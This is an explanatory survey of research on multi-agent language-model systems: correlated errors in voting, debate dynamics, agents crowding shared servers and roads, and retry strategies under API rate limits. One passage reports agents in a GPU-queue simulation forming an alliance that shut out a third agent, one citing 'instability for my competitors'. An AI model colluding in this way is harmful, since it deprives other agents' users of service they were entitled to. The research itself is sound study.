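Independence is the condition that copies of one model are least likely to meet. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Krishna Ladha, who showed in 1992 that the majority's advantage weakens as votes become positively correlated. A correlation of *ρ* between any two agents' being right multiplies the variance of votes by 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*, the same factor as for swings in demand. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the variance of the share of agents who are right therefore tends to *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*, instead of zero, as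 agents are added. This variance is the same for *N* correlated agents as for *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, a number that cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 2/7, or about 0.29, fifteen agents are equivalent to three independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to fewer than three and a half.

The effective number doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Two sets of questions can produce different majority results even if each agent is right 70% of the time and the correlation is 2/7 on both. In the first set, all the agents give the same answer to two questions in seven and answer the rest independently. Fifteen votes then raise accuracy to 88%, and more votes would raise it towards 91%. In the second set, each agent has a 90% chance of being right on six questions in ten and a 40% chance on the other four, which are harder. Fifteen votes then give about 69%,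 slightly worse than one agent, and more votes would lower accuracy towards 60%, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong on the hard questions.

Copies of one model that answer separately are probably closer to the second case. They differ only through random sampling, so a question that misleads one copy will tend to mislead most of them. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how alike such answers are. On hard multiple-choice questions, copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 0.97 for agreement before any discussion, where 1 means they always give the same answer. They estimated that after debate, even a very large team would have the variety of about 1.2 independent agents on these questions, and about 1.8 on difficult arithmetic problems. These estimates count shared right answers as well as shared mistakes,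 so a low figure for a strong model isn't necessarily a bad sign.

Mixing different models is the usual remedy. When Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed Qwen with models from two other developers, the ceiling rose to about 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions and 2.9 on the arithmetic, which is still small for a team of 30. Different developers' models also share blind spots. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 models on four tasks, reports that the models often make errors on the same cases. Lower correlation doesn't always improve the vote, either. In an exploratory run by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, mixing two models noticeably reduced the correlation but left voting accuracy almost unchanged.

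### When talking lowers accuracy

Discussion gives agents a chance to correct one another, and also a chance to talk one another out of right answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* has a simple model of the balance. In each round of discussion, an agent that is wrong becomes right with probability *a*, and an agent that is right becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of agents are right before the round, the change in that share is, on average,

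(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

This is negative whenever *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2, wrong agents are more likely to be corrected than right agents are to be misled, and the threshold is 0.6. If 80% of agents start out right, the round corrects 30% of the wrong 20%, a gain of 6 points, and misleads 20% of the right 80%, a loss of 16 points. Accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.7. If only 40% start out right, the gain is 18 points and the loss is 8, so accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The first group gets worse despite the higher correction rate because it has four times as many right agents who can be misled as wrong agents who can be corrected.

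With these values, each further round halves the distance to 0.6. The strong group goes from 0.7 to 0.65 and the weak one from 0.5 to 0.55, so after enough discussion both end up close to 0.6, however good their agents were to begin with.

The model depends heavily on *a* and *b* staying constant, however many agents are on each side. Suppose instead that five independent agents, each right 80% of the time, discuss a question and all adopt the majority's answer. Each is then right 94% of the time. If each starts out right 40% of the time, the same rule lowers that to 32%. Strong groups then gain and weak ones lose, which is the reverse of the model's prediction. Real agents presumably fall between these two cases, since a wrong agent has more reason to change its mind when it hears from four right colleagues than when it hears from one.

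But even in groups that follow the majority, discussion achieves nothing that a vote wouldn't. In the constant-rate model, a vote without discussion is clearly better for strong groups. Five independent agents, each with an accuracy of 80%, would be right 94% of the time if they voted before the discussion, but only 84% if they voted after one round of it.

Discussion also makes the agents' answers more alike, which reduces the value of any later vote. Bertalanič and Fortuna model this by assuming that an agent outside the majority adopts the most common answer with probability *α* for each colleague it hears giving that answer. When the agents already mostly agree, the remaining disagreement shrinks by a factor of about (1 − *α*)^(*kτ*) after *τ* rounds in which each agent reads *k* colleagues. (This *k* is not Gunther's.) Reading four colleagues in one round should therefore have about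 the same effect as reading one colleague in each of four rounds. In their tests, settings with the same *kτ* reached similar levels of agreement, though the match was loose when there was only one round. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked agents to identify which member of a team had caused a failure, agents that read one another's assessments before voting tended to converge on the same member, often the wrong one.

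A reliable checker raises the threshold. Suppose the team runs a test after each proposed change, and the test lets through 90% of changes to a right answer but only 10% of changes to a wrong one. Then *a* falls to 0.27 and *b* to 0.02, and the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.93. The group that started at 0.8 now improves to about 0.84. But a single agent could use the same test, so a fair comparison has to give it to both the team and the single agent.

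Measured values of *a* and *b* also need careful interpretation, because agents change their answers even without being persuaded. If every agent ignored the discussion and answered afresh, a wrong answer would become right with probability *p* and a right one would become wrong with probability 1 − *p*. The threshold would then equal *p*, and accuracy would stay the same even though many answers changed. To separate the effect of persuasion from that of reconsidering, Bertalanič and Fortuna showed some agents only their own earlier answer, and others only answers to unrelated questions. On the difficult arithmetic problems, where accuracy started at about 10%, agents reviewing their own answers gained 18.2 percentage points and debating agents gained 16.4. The benefit of discussion in that experiment seems to have come from answering again.

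### What to expect from a team

Together, the four arguments favour a team when the work divides cleanly and a single agent is often wrong. Dividing the work saves time, and agents that read different material may find evidence that one overloaded agent would miss. If a single agent is often wrong, a team also has more errors to correct and fewer right answers to lose. The case for a team is weakest when each step depends on the one before and a single agent is usually right. Extra agents then save no time, information can be lost at every handover, and there are more right answers that discussion could overturn.

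In other cases the arguments conflict. If an agent is very accurate at a job that divides well, a team will probably finish sooner but be no more accurate. If an agent is often wrong at a job that can't be divided, such as a long proof, splitting up the proof is unlikely to help, but having several agents each attempt the whole proof might, provided that the right answer is the most common one or there is a way to check it.

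These formulas don't give a general cutoff for "low" accuracy. The threshold for discussion was 0.6 in one example and 0.93 in another, and it depends on quantities that someone has to measure for each model and task. Kim and colleagues estimated from experiments, not from these formulas, that the turning point is about 45% for tasks that use tools.

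## Experiments in which agents compete for limited capacity

In theory, similar agents that read the same information will crowd a shared resource in some rounds and leave it idle in others. Several experiments from 2026 test whether language models do this. In most of them, the agents can't communicate and each pursues its own interests. The resource is a simple simulation, so the researchers can count every refused request and unused place.

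### Seven small models and one resource

Johnson had seven agents compete for a resource with between one and six places. Their models, which don't reason or call tools, have 124 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They are tiny by current standards because he wanted models that could run on a device without reliable internet. Each round, a model reads recent demand as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit. A program outside the model then adds up the probabilities the model gave to the digits from zero to the capacity. This sum, *f*, is the model's forecast of the chance that there will be room.

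Each agent also has a disposition, *d*, between 0 and 1. It requests a place with probability

*df* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)

If the forecast gives a 30% chance of room, a pure follower (*d* = 1) requests 30% of the time and a pure anti-follower (*d* = 0) requests 70% of the time. An agent with *d* = 0.5 requests 50% of the time whatever the forecast. When demand stays within capacity, the agents that requested gain a point and the others lose one. When demand exceeds capacity, the agents that held back gain the point instead.

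Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Models | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | identical | each agent requests with a fixed probability |
| 2 | identical | dispositions change with experience |
| 3 | six different models | every agent follows its forecast |
| 4 | six different models | dispositions change with experience |
| 5 | six different models | as level 4, and agents also belong to groups, which he calls tribes |

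Johnson ran levels 3 to 5 at each capacity 20 times, with a different random seed and 500 rounds each time, and calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically. When places were scarce, level 1 overloaded the resource least and level 2 most. With four or more places, levels 4 and 5 did best, and at the highest capacities they almost never caused an overload. The curves for all five levels cross where capacity is about half the population. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps. He advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical cheap software, and a city with five stations to invest in diverse models that learn.

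But the level that did best under scarcity doesn't use a language model's forecast. Johnson set each agent's probability of requesting at *C*/*N*, the capacity divided by the population, so that expected demand always equals capacity. Agents at the other levels know neither number. The outside program does use the capacity to calculate *f*, but it doesn't adjust the result to make demand fit. With one place and seven agents, agents requesting with probability *C*/*N* overload the resource in 26% of rounds, while level 5 agents do so in 91.5%. This is good evidence that knowing the right probability is useful, but much weaker evidence that simple models do better than sophisticated ones.

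The crossing near one half may also occur simply because demand at level 5 changes little with capacity. Average demand stays at three or four agents even when there are five or six places. If it is about that high at every capacity, the fleet will nearly always exceed a capacity of one and hardly ever exceed a capacity of six. At a capacity of six, it will also leave two or three places empty in an average round, which the overload rate doesn't measure. The level-1 coin exceeds a capacity of six in 34% of rounds, but it fills far more of the places.

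Johnson reports that at a capacity of one, level 5 overloads the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet followers win 84.2% of the time. He describes this as some individuals profiting while the system fails. But an agent that requests the resource can win only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so followers must get at least 75.7 of those 84.2 percentage points by staying away. After many crowded rounds, the models probably forecast another, so followers hold back and anti-followers request. Three anti-followers are enough to overload a single place, which makes the forecast correct and gives the followers a point but no access to the resource.

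A separate program, not the models, forms the tribes. It puts agents into groups, tracks each agent's loyalty to its group, and moves disloyal agents to the group that best matches their disposition. The models never see any of this. Agents usually ended up in two opposed groups of three with one left over, as their starting dispositions, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, would already suggest. In a version with 15 agents, adding the groups cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of six but raised it by 8.9 points at a capacity of ten. Johnson acknowledges that it is an open question whether agents would form such groups through interaction alone.

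### Commercial models in the same game

In the companion study, Mori and Johnson gave a similar game to commercial models, in groups of three or four competing for one or two places. They told these agents the capacity and the number of players, so the agents could have calculated the calibrated probability. The larger models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku.

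With four agents and two places, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a fair coin, the expected rate would have been 31.25%. Both groups of models did worse than chance, but the difference between them is hard to interpret. Mori and Johnson point out that, along with model size, their 43 runs varied the number of agents, the capacity, the agents' personalities and the source of randomness, often at the same time.

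The short personality descriptions in the prompt had a large effect. In groups of three larger models competing for one place, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, about as often as calibrated coins. Contrarians did so in 70%, agents that believed in trends in 81%, and optimists in 89%. The 64-point difference between cautious and optimistic agents is more than three times the gap between larger and smaller models, so a slightly different mix of personalities could account for much of that gap.

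Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads mainly to similar reasoning, which leads agents to act in unison. But their figures fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that most of the overloads came from agents requesting too often. By their measure of correlation, the three optimists' choices were nearly independent, and three independent agents that each request in about 79% of rounds would overload a single place just as often. The measure is not very informative when agents request almost every time, so it can't rule out some shared reasoning. Of the 154 agents across all runs, nearly half belonged to a cluster that requested in about 85% of rounds on average. Three of them requested in every round and never got a place.

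A quarter of the agents had the opposite problem and requested a place in only a fifth of rounds. Their longest spell without a place averaged 73.5 rounds, in runs of at most 100, which an operator watching for overloads wouldn't notice.

The agents in these runs couldn't communicate with each other. Mori and Johnson describe an earlier experiment by Takata and colleagues in which 20 language-model agents could communicate and form social groups around a simulated bar. Attendance still settled slightly above capacity, so communication didn't fully prevent overcrowding.

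### Sixteen jobs and two servers

In both of Johnson's experiments, an agent could gain by staying away. Ezaki and colleagues used a task closer to real computing work, in which every agent has one job to finish before a deadline. Sixteen agents each choose between server A, server B and waiting, for up to four rounds. If a server receives more requests than it can handle, a lottery decides which ones succeed, and the rest must try again. Each decision is a new call to the model, which receives the latest shared report and the agent's own record of past requests.

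In the simplest version, server A can process six jobs a round, server B can process two, and neither server fails. Ezaki and colleagues ran 12 groups of 16 agents on GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, without extended reasoning. They showed the agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In every group, all 16 agents chose A. The ten that A rejected then saw that B had received no requests, and all ten moved there. B could take only two, and the remaining eight all went back to A.

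The two servers together can process 16 jobs in two rounds, but these groups needed four rounds. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again and the jobs finished sooner. Retrying A was better because A had three times B's capacity.

The same counts helped when a server failed. In the main version of the experiment, server A went down for two rounds and then recovered, but the shared status report was two rounds old and still listed A as unavailable. The request counts were only one round old, so they showed sooner when a request to A had succeeded. In one set of conditions, agents on Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74.0% of deadlines without the counts and 19.8% with them. Telling agents that A might recover also helped. With one report layout and the counts visible, a 69-word explanation cut Luna's missed deadlines from 60.9% to 6.8%, even though it gave no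 recovery time. A reminder of similar length about existing rules cut them only to 51.6%.

The report's format also affected whether agents tried the recovered server. The researchers fixed the first two rounds so that no agent had tried A, gave every agent the explanation, and hid the request counts. With a compact report, 1.4% of Haiku agents tried the recovered server. A longer report contained the same capacity figures but gave each server its own timestamp and marked the values as delayed. With that version, 99.3% of Haiku agents tried the recovered server. For Luna, the figures were 0.7% with the compact report and 58.3% with the longer one. The longer report had a drawback, because Haiku agents then sent almost no requests to B.

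To separate learning about A from sharing it, Ezaki and colleagues constructed a final round with nine jobs left, six places at A and two at B. They showed all nine agents a record of one successful request to A. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

In all 24 groups of Haiku agents that knew A might recover, all nine agents chose A. Six jobs finished and B's two places went unused, whereas sending seven agents to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. Each agent had a six in nine chance of success at A and would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched to B. The agents therefore weren't serving their own interests either, although they hadn't been told that nine jobs remained. Adding that number to the report didn't change the Haiku agents' choices, but it moved Luna's towards A with one report layout and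 away from A with the other.

The researchers then tested five models. Luna completed an average of 6.04 jobs, and Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 6.00. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed only 4.88, for a different reason. Its agents spread out but favoured B, the smaller server. No model reached the average of 7.40 jobs that nine independent agents would complete if each chose A with probability 0.74.

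Sharing the good news did not necessarily do harm. Sol completed only 2.12 jobs without the record, because few of its agents tried A. The record made almost no difference to Luna and Haiku, and Gemini's average fell by one job. But Luna and Haiku behaved differently when the researchers sent the same prompt on different occasions. Without the record, the share of Luna's requests that went to A ranged from 27% to 52%, so the choice rate in one of these tests isn't a fixed property of the model.

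Crowding onto one server also isn't always wasteful. If six jobs were left instead of nine, server A could finish them all. If there were a second round, the three agents that missed out could try again. Ezaki and colleagues tested both cases with Luna and Haiku, and the loss disappeared in every group.

### Giving agents different numbers

Ezaki and colleagues tested whether copies of a model would spread out if their prompts differed. They added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, while in others each received a different one. Across all the groups, both versions used the same prompts equally often, so any difference in results must come from how the researchers distributed the prompts among the groups.

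| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The figures are the average number of jobs completed in the final round, out of a possible eight. Sol sent almost the same share of requests to A with shared numbers (160 of 216) as with different ones (158 of 216). Each group split between A and B when its agents had different numbers, but whole groups chose together when the numbers were shared, and in seven of those 24 groups most agents went to B, which could serve only two.

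Luna and Haiku mostly ignored the number. In a separate test, Opus refused to answer 72 of 216 prompts that contained one. Haiku did better with clear instructions. When the researchers told agents with a number below 0.22 to use B and all others to use A, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. A looser rule sent agents with low numbers to B and let the rest choose. It helped Haiku but reduced Luna's total from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of the agents free to choose also went to B.

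An earlier experiment, reported in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), explains why a meaningless number can change a decision. Agents in groups of four each decided whether to participate in an activity. The group's loss was the squared difference between the share of agents that participated and a target, usually one third. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long random string like those software uses to label users or records.

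Some models used the identifier to decide whether to participate, without being asked to. The identifier is a number written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. One that begins with "3f" is about a quarter of the way up the possible range, and one that begins with "a0" is more than 60% of the way up. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to participate if the identifier was in the bottom third. This works well for a single agent with a random identifier, since it will participate about a third of the time.

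With private identifiers, the groups' losses were between 0.041 and 0.051, close to the 0.056 expected from independent coin flips. When all four agents saw the same identifier, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, and the losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19, compared with 0.111 if no agent had ever participated. The average participation rate barely changed, so testing agents individually would not have revealed the problem. Without any identifier, 39% of Sol's groups were unanimous, near the 33% expected by chance, so identical prompts alone weren't enough to cause the unanimity.

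Identifiers can fail even when they are all different. One common format starts with the time of creation, so identifiers created in the same millisecond begin with the same digits. In 2026 those digits put every such identifier in the bottom 1% of the range of possible values, so more than 90% of Sol and Gemini agents participated, nearly three times the target.

Ezaki and colleagues also told each agent to participate with a probability of one third, at random and independently of the others. When the agents shared an identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected by chance. GPT-6 Luna was less affected even without that instruction, with 33% of its groups unanimous. Changing the label from "agent_id" to "record_id" also weakened the effect, but didn't remove it for Sol. Agents working on the same support ticket might well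 share its number, so an operator who wants varied choices should probably generate random numbers in ordinary code and give each agent its own.

### A warning that keeps the road empty

If agents crowd together because they ignore one another, an obvious remedy is to remind them that others are making the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with 50 agents that chose between two identical roads each day. A road used by *n* of the *N* agents takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. Every journey takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly, and the average is 60.8 minutes if each agent independently tosses a coin to choose a road.

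The agents, which ran on GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, remembered their own last five journeys. With no other information, nearly all of them switched roads every day and the average journey took 96 minutes. Publishing the previous day's travel times reduced this to 71 minutes. Naming the less crowded road reduced it to 64, the best result. When that tip also warned that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, the average rose to 95 minutes.

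With the warning, about 96% of agents used the same road. They apparently expected the others to take the recommended road, so they avoided it. Because it stayed nearly empty, the next day's tip recommended it again. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the journey on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would need 26.4 minutes. Hardly any agents switched, and all ten groups remained stuck in this pattern even when the runs were extended to 100 rounds.

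Warning only some of the agents shortened journeys. In groups of 20, journeys averaged 71 minutes when everyone received travel times without a warning, 65 when five agents received the tip and warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. Traffic was more balanced when a few agents avoided the quieter road and the rest tended to choose it.

The researchers also paid 240 people to play, in 12 groups of 20. Their journeys averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning, the same as if each person had chosen a road by tossing a coin. People followed the tip about half the time on average, but some nearly always took the quieter road and others nearly always avoided it. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip on fewer than 10% of days. The differences among people probably helped balance traffic, though the experiment didn't isolate their effect. People and agents also played at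 different times and with different incentives.

In mixed groups, people learned to use the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the people's journeys averaged 43.5 minutes and the agents' averaged 80.2. The group average of 71 minutes was much shorter than the 96 minutes for an all-agent group, but nearly all the remaining delay fell on the agents. If the agents had been acting for customers, those customers would have had longer journeys on average than the people who chose for themselves.

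All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react to the same information. This may have encouraged them to outguess one another even without the warning. The effect also varied by model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model's agents became stuck on one road.

### Capture by an alliance

Huang and colleagues studied agents that, unlike those above, could do each other favours. In each simulation, a fixed program runs the environment and uses a preset rule to determine whether a failure has occurred. The researchers repeat each condition, changing only how the agents interact.

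In one simulation, three agents, A, B and C, compete for a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Each has a job with a six-hour first stage and a four-hour second stage. The first 20 hours of GPU time cost $30 an hour and later hours cost $150. An agent starts with $180, enough for the first stage at the lower rate, and receives $500 for completing it. The second stage costs $120 at the lower rate but $600 at the higher rate, so an agent that misses the cheaper hours can't afford to finish.

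The agents queue in the order A, B, C, and each goes to the back after completing a stage. But an agent that has just finished a stage may move another to the front by "guaranteeing" it. In four of six trials, A used its guarantee after its first stage, each time moving C ahead of B, which was next in line. C guaranteed A in four of the six trials and B in the other two. A described C as an ally in some of its recorded reasons. In other trials, A noted that the move made no difference to its own profit but created "instability for my competitors at no cost to me".

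When guarantees were free, A and C tended to take turns, used all 20 cheap hours and completed both jobs, while B completed nothing. Huang and colleagues call this priority monopolisation. When each guarantee cost $80, A and C cooperated only briefly, and the researchers counted fewer monopolisation failures. Working through the queue's rules suggests that this was a poor bargain.

| Guarantees | Stages run at the cheap rate | Cheap hours used | Jobs completed |
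|---|---|---|---|
| Never used | A, B, C | 18 | 0 |
| Free | A, C, A, C | 20 | 2 |
| $80 each | A, C, A | 16 | 1 |

Huang and colleagues didn't run the case in which nobody uses a guarantee, but the prices imply that all three agents would complete their first stage and none could afford the second. With the fee, A finished its job, and the four remaining cheap hours were too few for B's first stage. A monopolisation failure is counted only when a few agents use up all the cheap time, so leaving some of it idle can reduce the number of failures even as fewer jobs get done. Since 20 hours are only enough for two complete jobs, at least one agent had to go without a finished job in every version. The alliance was unfair to B but produced the most work.

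Six trials show that such alliances can form, but are too few to estimate how common they are. Across their experiments on strategic behaviour, Huang and colleagues report that warnings and appeals to fairness in the prompt often fail if agents still benefit from exploiting others and nothing enforces the rule. Separately from monopolisation, they list a related danger, "competitive resource overreach", which concerns congestion and can occur without any alliance.

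### Resources that run out

The best-known test of agents with a depletable resource is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules of its fishing version. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and each round every agent privately chooses how much to take. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 units. If the stock falls below five units, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 rounds. GovSim also has versions with a shared pasture and with factories polluting a river.

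If five agents each take ten units per round, they leave 50, which grow back to 100, so they can repeat this for all 12 rounds and catch 600 units in total. If each takes 12, the stock recovers only to 80 after the first round and 40 after the second, and the agents empty the lake in the third, with a total catch of 160. Taking the extra two units looks harmless in the first round because every agent catches more and the lake is still 80% full afterwards.

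GovSim's agents can talk between harvests, unlike the agents choosing servers or roads. Even so, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most of Piatti and colleagues' groups failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes this mainly to the models' inability to work out the long-term consequences of what they took. In some runs, Piatti and colleagues helped the agents by adding a line to the prompt that stated what would happen to the resource if everyone took the same amount. They called this universalisation.

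Those results concern models from 2024 or earlier, and more recent work has mostly changed the game's rules. *Theory of Scene* removes both the discussion and the universalisation line, so agents must restrain themselves without help. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent a formal right to take everything left, whereas all of GovSim's agents had equal rights. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the relationships among teams of three and five agents, using GPT-4.1 and three other models. It keeps GovSim's measures of survival, total catch, overuse and inequality. Inequality is measured separately because a fishery can survive while only one agent benefits.

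*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents govern their own fishery. After each harvest they discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent for taking too much, transfer fish between agents or expel a member. In the harshest version, the lake can't support all five agents through fishing alone. The agents readily proposed laws to expel members but almost never passed them, even when expelling someone would have saved the rest of the group.

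Like Ostrom's fishers, these agents could make and enforce rules, so the obstacle was reaching agreement. An operator might prefer agents that hesitate to expel one another, especially if each works for a different customer, so this was not simply a failure of cooperation.

### Whether a stronger model helps

Stronger models might well do better in GovSim. If the main difficulty is working out that each agent can safely take ten units, better reasoning should help, and it doesn't matter if all five agents reason in the same way, because the right action is the same for each of them. But an agent that understands the arithmetic may still decide to take more. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites experiments with other cooperation games in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably make agents cooperate.

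In the two-server test, the right action isn't the same for every agent, and reasoning didn't solve the problem. Sol and Opus used a medium amount of reasoning and crowded onto server A as completely as Haiku, which used little. The ability to benefit from different numbers didn't depend on reasoning either. Sol benefited, but so did Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ran with minimal reasoning.

Reasoning had mixed effects in the road experiment. Under the warning, GPT-5.4 mini's journeys averaged 91.5 minutes without reasoning and between 70 and 75 minutes with reasoning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, became stuck on one road even without the warning, and its journeys averaged 92.4 minutes. Luna didn't get stuck without reasoning.

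The format of the information agents receive can matter more than which model they use. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents on a circle read a description of where the others were, then chose whether to move forwards, move back or stay. GPT agents synchronized in every matched group when the description was a numerical summary and in none when it was a histogram (a count of agents at each position). Claude agents did the reverse at the stronger of two settings for agents' influence on one another. A ranking of models based on one format could therefore be wrong for another.

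There is little evidence that a fleet of different models is safer than copies of one. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combined models, but they did compare the models' answers to the same identifiers. Sol and the Gemini models agreed 91% to 95% of the time, while independent choices would have matched about 53% of the time. If the models' decision rules are that similar, an operator who mixes them may get little of the variety that kept the human drivers evenly spread across the roads.

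## Load tests: rate limits, shared tools and shared files

In the simulated games, an agent that missed out on a place lost one round, but on a real service, a refused request can make an agent fail its whole task. Agents that share files can also ruin one another's work even when no request is refused. The evidence in this section comes from engineers who ran agents, or programs imitating them, against servers and code repositories. Most of these engineers were testing their own remedies.

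### From a refusal to a lost job

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists per-minute caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens. A customer who exceeds any of them gets error 429, which may include the number of seconds to wait. The caps apply to a whole organisation, according to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, so agents in one department can use up the allowance of agents in another. A sharp rise in traffic can also trigger a 429, so starting 50 agents at once may cause one.

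If agents retry their refused requests at the same time, they overload the service again, as in the earlier example of twenty agents on one API key. After a few attempts, some of the agents' software stops retrying. An agent that stops halfway through a task loses its history unless something has saved that history, and it may leave files half edited. Whoever restarts it pays for the same tokens again.

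Suppose a service accepts ten requests a second, and 100 agents each send one at the same moment. The service accepts ten and refuses 90. If every refused agent waits exactly two seconds before retrying, 90 requests arrive together, then 80, then 70, and the service is idle every other second.

| Wait before each retry | Requests sent in total | Time until the last agent succeeds | Agents that succeed within six attempts |
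|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 seconds | 550 | 18 seconds | 60 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8… seconds | 550 | 511 seconds | 60 |
| A random whole number of seconds from 1 to 20 | about 190 | about 20 seconds | all 100, almost always |

The second rule is exponential backoff, in which the wait doubles after each refusal. It is meant to reduce the load on the service, but here the agents still retry at the same time, with longer gaps between attempts. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns about these clusters of retries and recommends adding a random delay, known as jitter. Most of Amazon's software development kits now support both backoff and jitter, according to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*.

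*ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a test of switching between model providers in which 100 requests moved at once to a backup that allowed 15 a minute. The software retried each refused request after exactly two seconds, and the proxy (the program relaying the requests) crashed repeatedly. Retrying the 85 refused requests every two seconds amounts to 2,550 requests a minute, 170 times the limit. Adding jitter (random variation in the wait) spread the retries out and let the limit reset, but no retry rule could have got all 100 requests through in much less than six minutes.

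Jitter also doesn't reduce the number of retries when nearly every request fails. Software that retries each failure twice sends three requests instead of one. If the request passes through a second program that also retries twice, the final service receives nine. *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (tianpan.co, 2026) uses this arithmetic to argue that a long outage calls for a cap on retries as well as random delays.

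### HiveMind

In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) report running 11 coding agents at once on a single API key on 15 April 2026. Three failed partway through after using about 45,000 tokens each, losing about 135,000 tokens and 15 minutes in total. The researchers say all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart, but they don't report testing this. Two of the failures were dropped connections and one was a 502, an error that relays return when the server behind them fails to answer properly. None was a 429, the error for exceeding a rate limit, and all the traffic went through one proxy, so the bottleneck may not have been Anthropic's rate limit.

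They then built HiveMind, a proxy that schedules agents' requests using methods from operating systems and networks.

Admission control limits how many requests can be in progress at once. If the limit is five, a sixth request waits until one of the others finishes.

Additive increase/multiplicative decrease adjusts that limit. The limit rises by 0.5 at each step while responses are quick, and halves when they slow down or an error occurs. A limit of 8 drops to 4 after one error and needs eight good steps to recover. Internet connections share congested links in the same way.

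Circuit breaking stops all requests for ten seconds once at least half of the recent ones have failed, provided there are 20 recent requests to judge by. HiveMind then lets one test request through and resumes normal traffic only if it succeeds.

HiveMind gives each agent a token budget. It warns the agent at 85% of the budget, and at 100% it saves the agent's state and stops it, so that one runaway agent can't use up the other agents' tokens.

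HiveMind also tracks how much of the rate limit is left and puts urgent and short tasks first. It retries failed requests itself, with growing, partly random waits, so the agent gets a slower reply instead of an error.

| Simulated agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors added | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | none | 0% | 0% |
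| 10 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with bursts of slow replies | 60 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 11, modelled on the incident | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | none | 100% | 0% |

When Agyemang and colleagues used only admission control in the 11-agent scenario, nine agents (81.8%) failed, because limiting traffic doesn't help an agent whose connection drops. They had expected admission control to be enough. With everything except retries switched on, seven agents failed. Removing admission control or rate-limit tracking made no difference, so retrying was the most important method.

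These results are weaker evidence about real fleets than they look. The server and agents were both mocks, and the researchers programmed the agents to stop at the first error they couldn't recover from. In the runs without added errors, the server's own refusals must have been enough to stop them. Real agent software often retries. For example, the software behind *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) retries a 429 up to eight times with jitter (random variation in the delays). Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents that each handle their own retries would all retry at the same time, but they didn't test agents that use jitter. The simulation therefore mainly shows that agents without retries fail, which its rules nearly guarantee.

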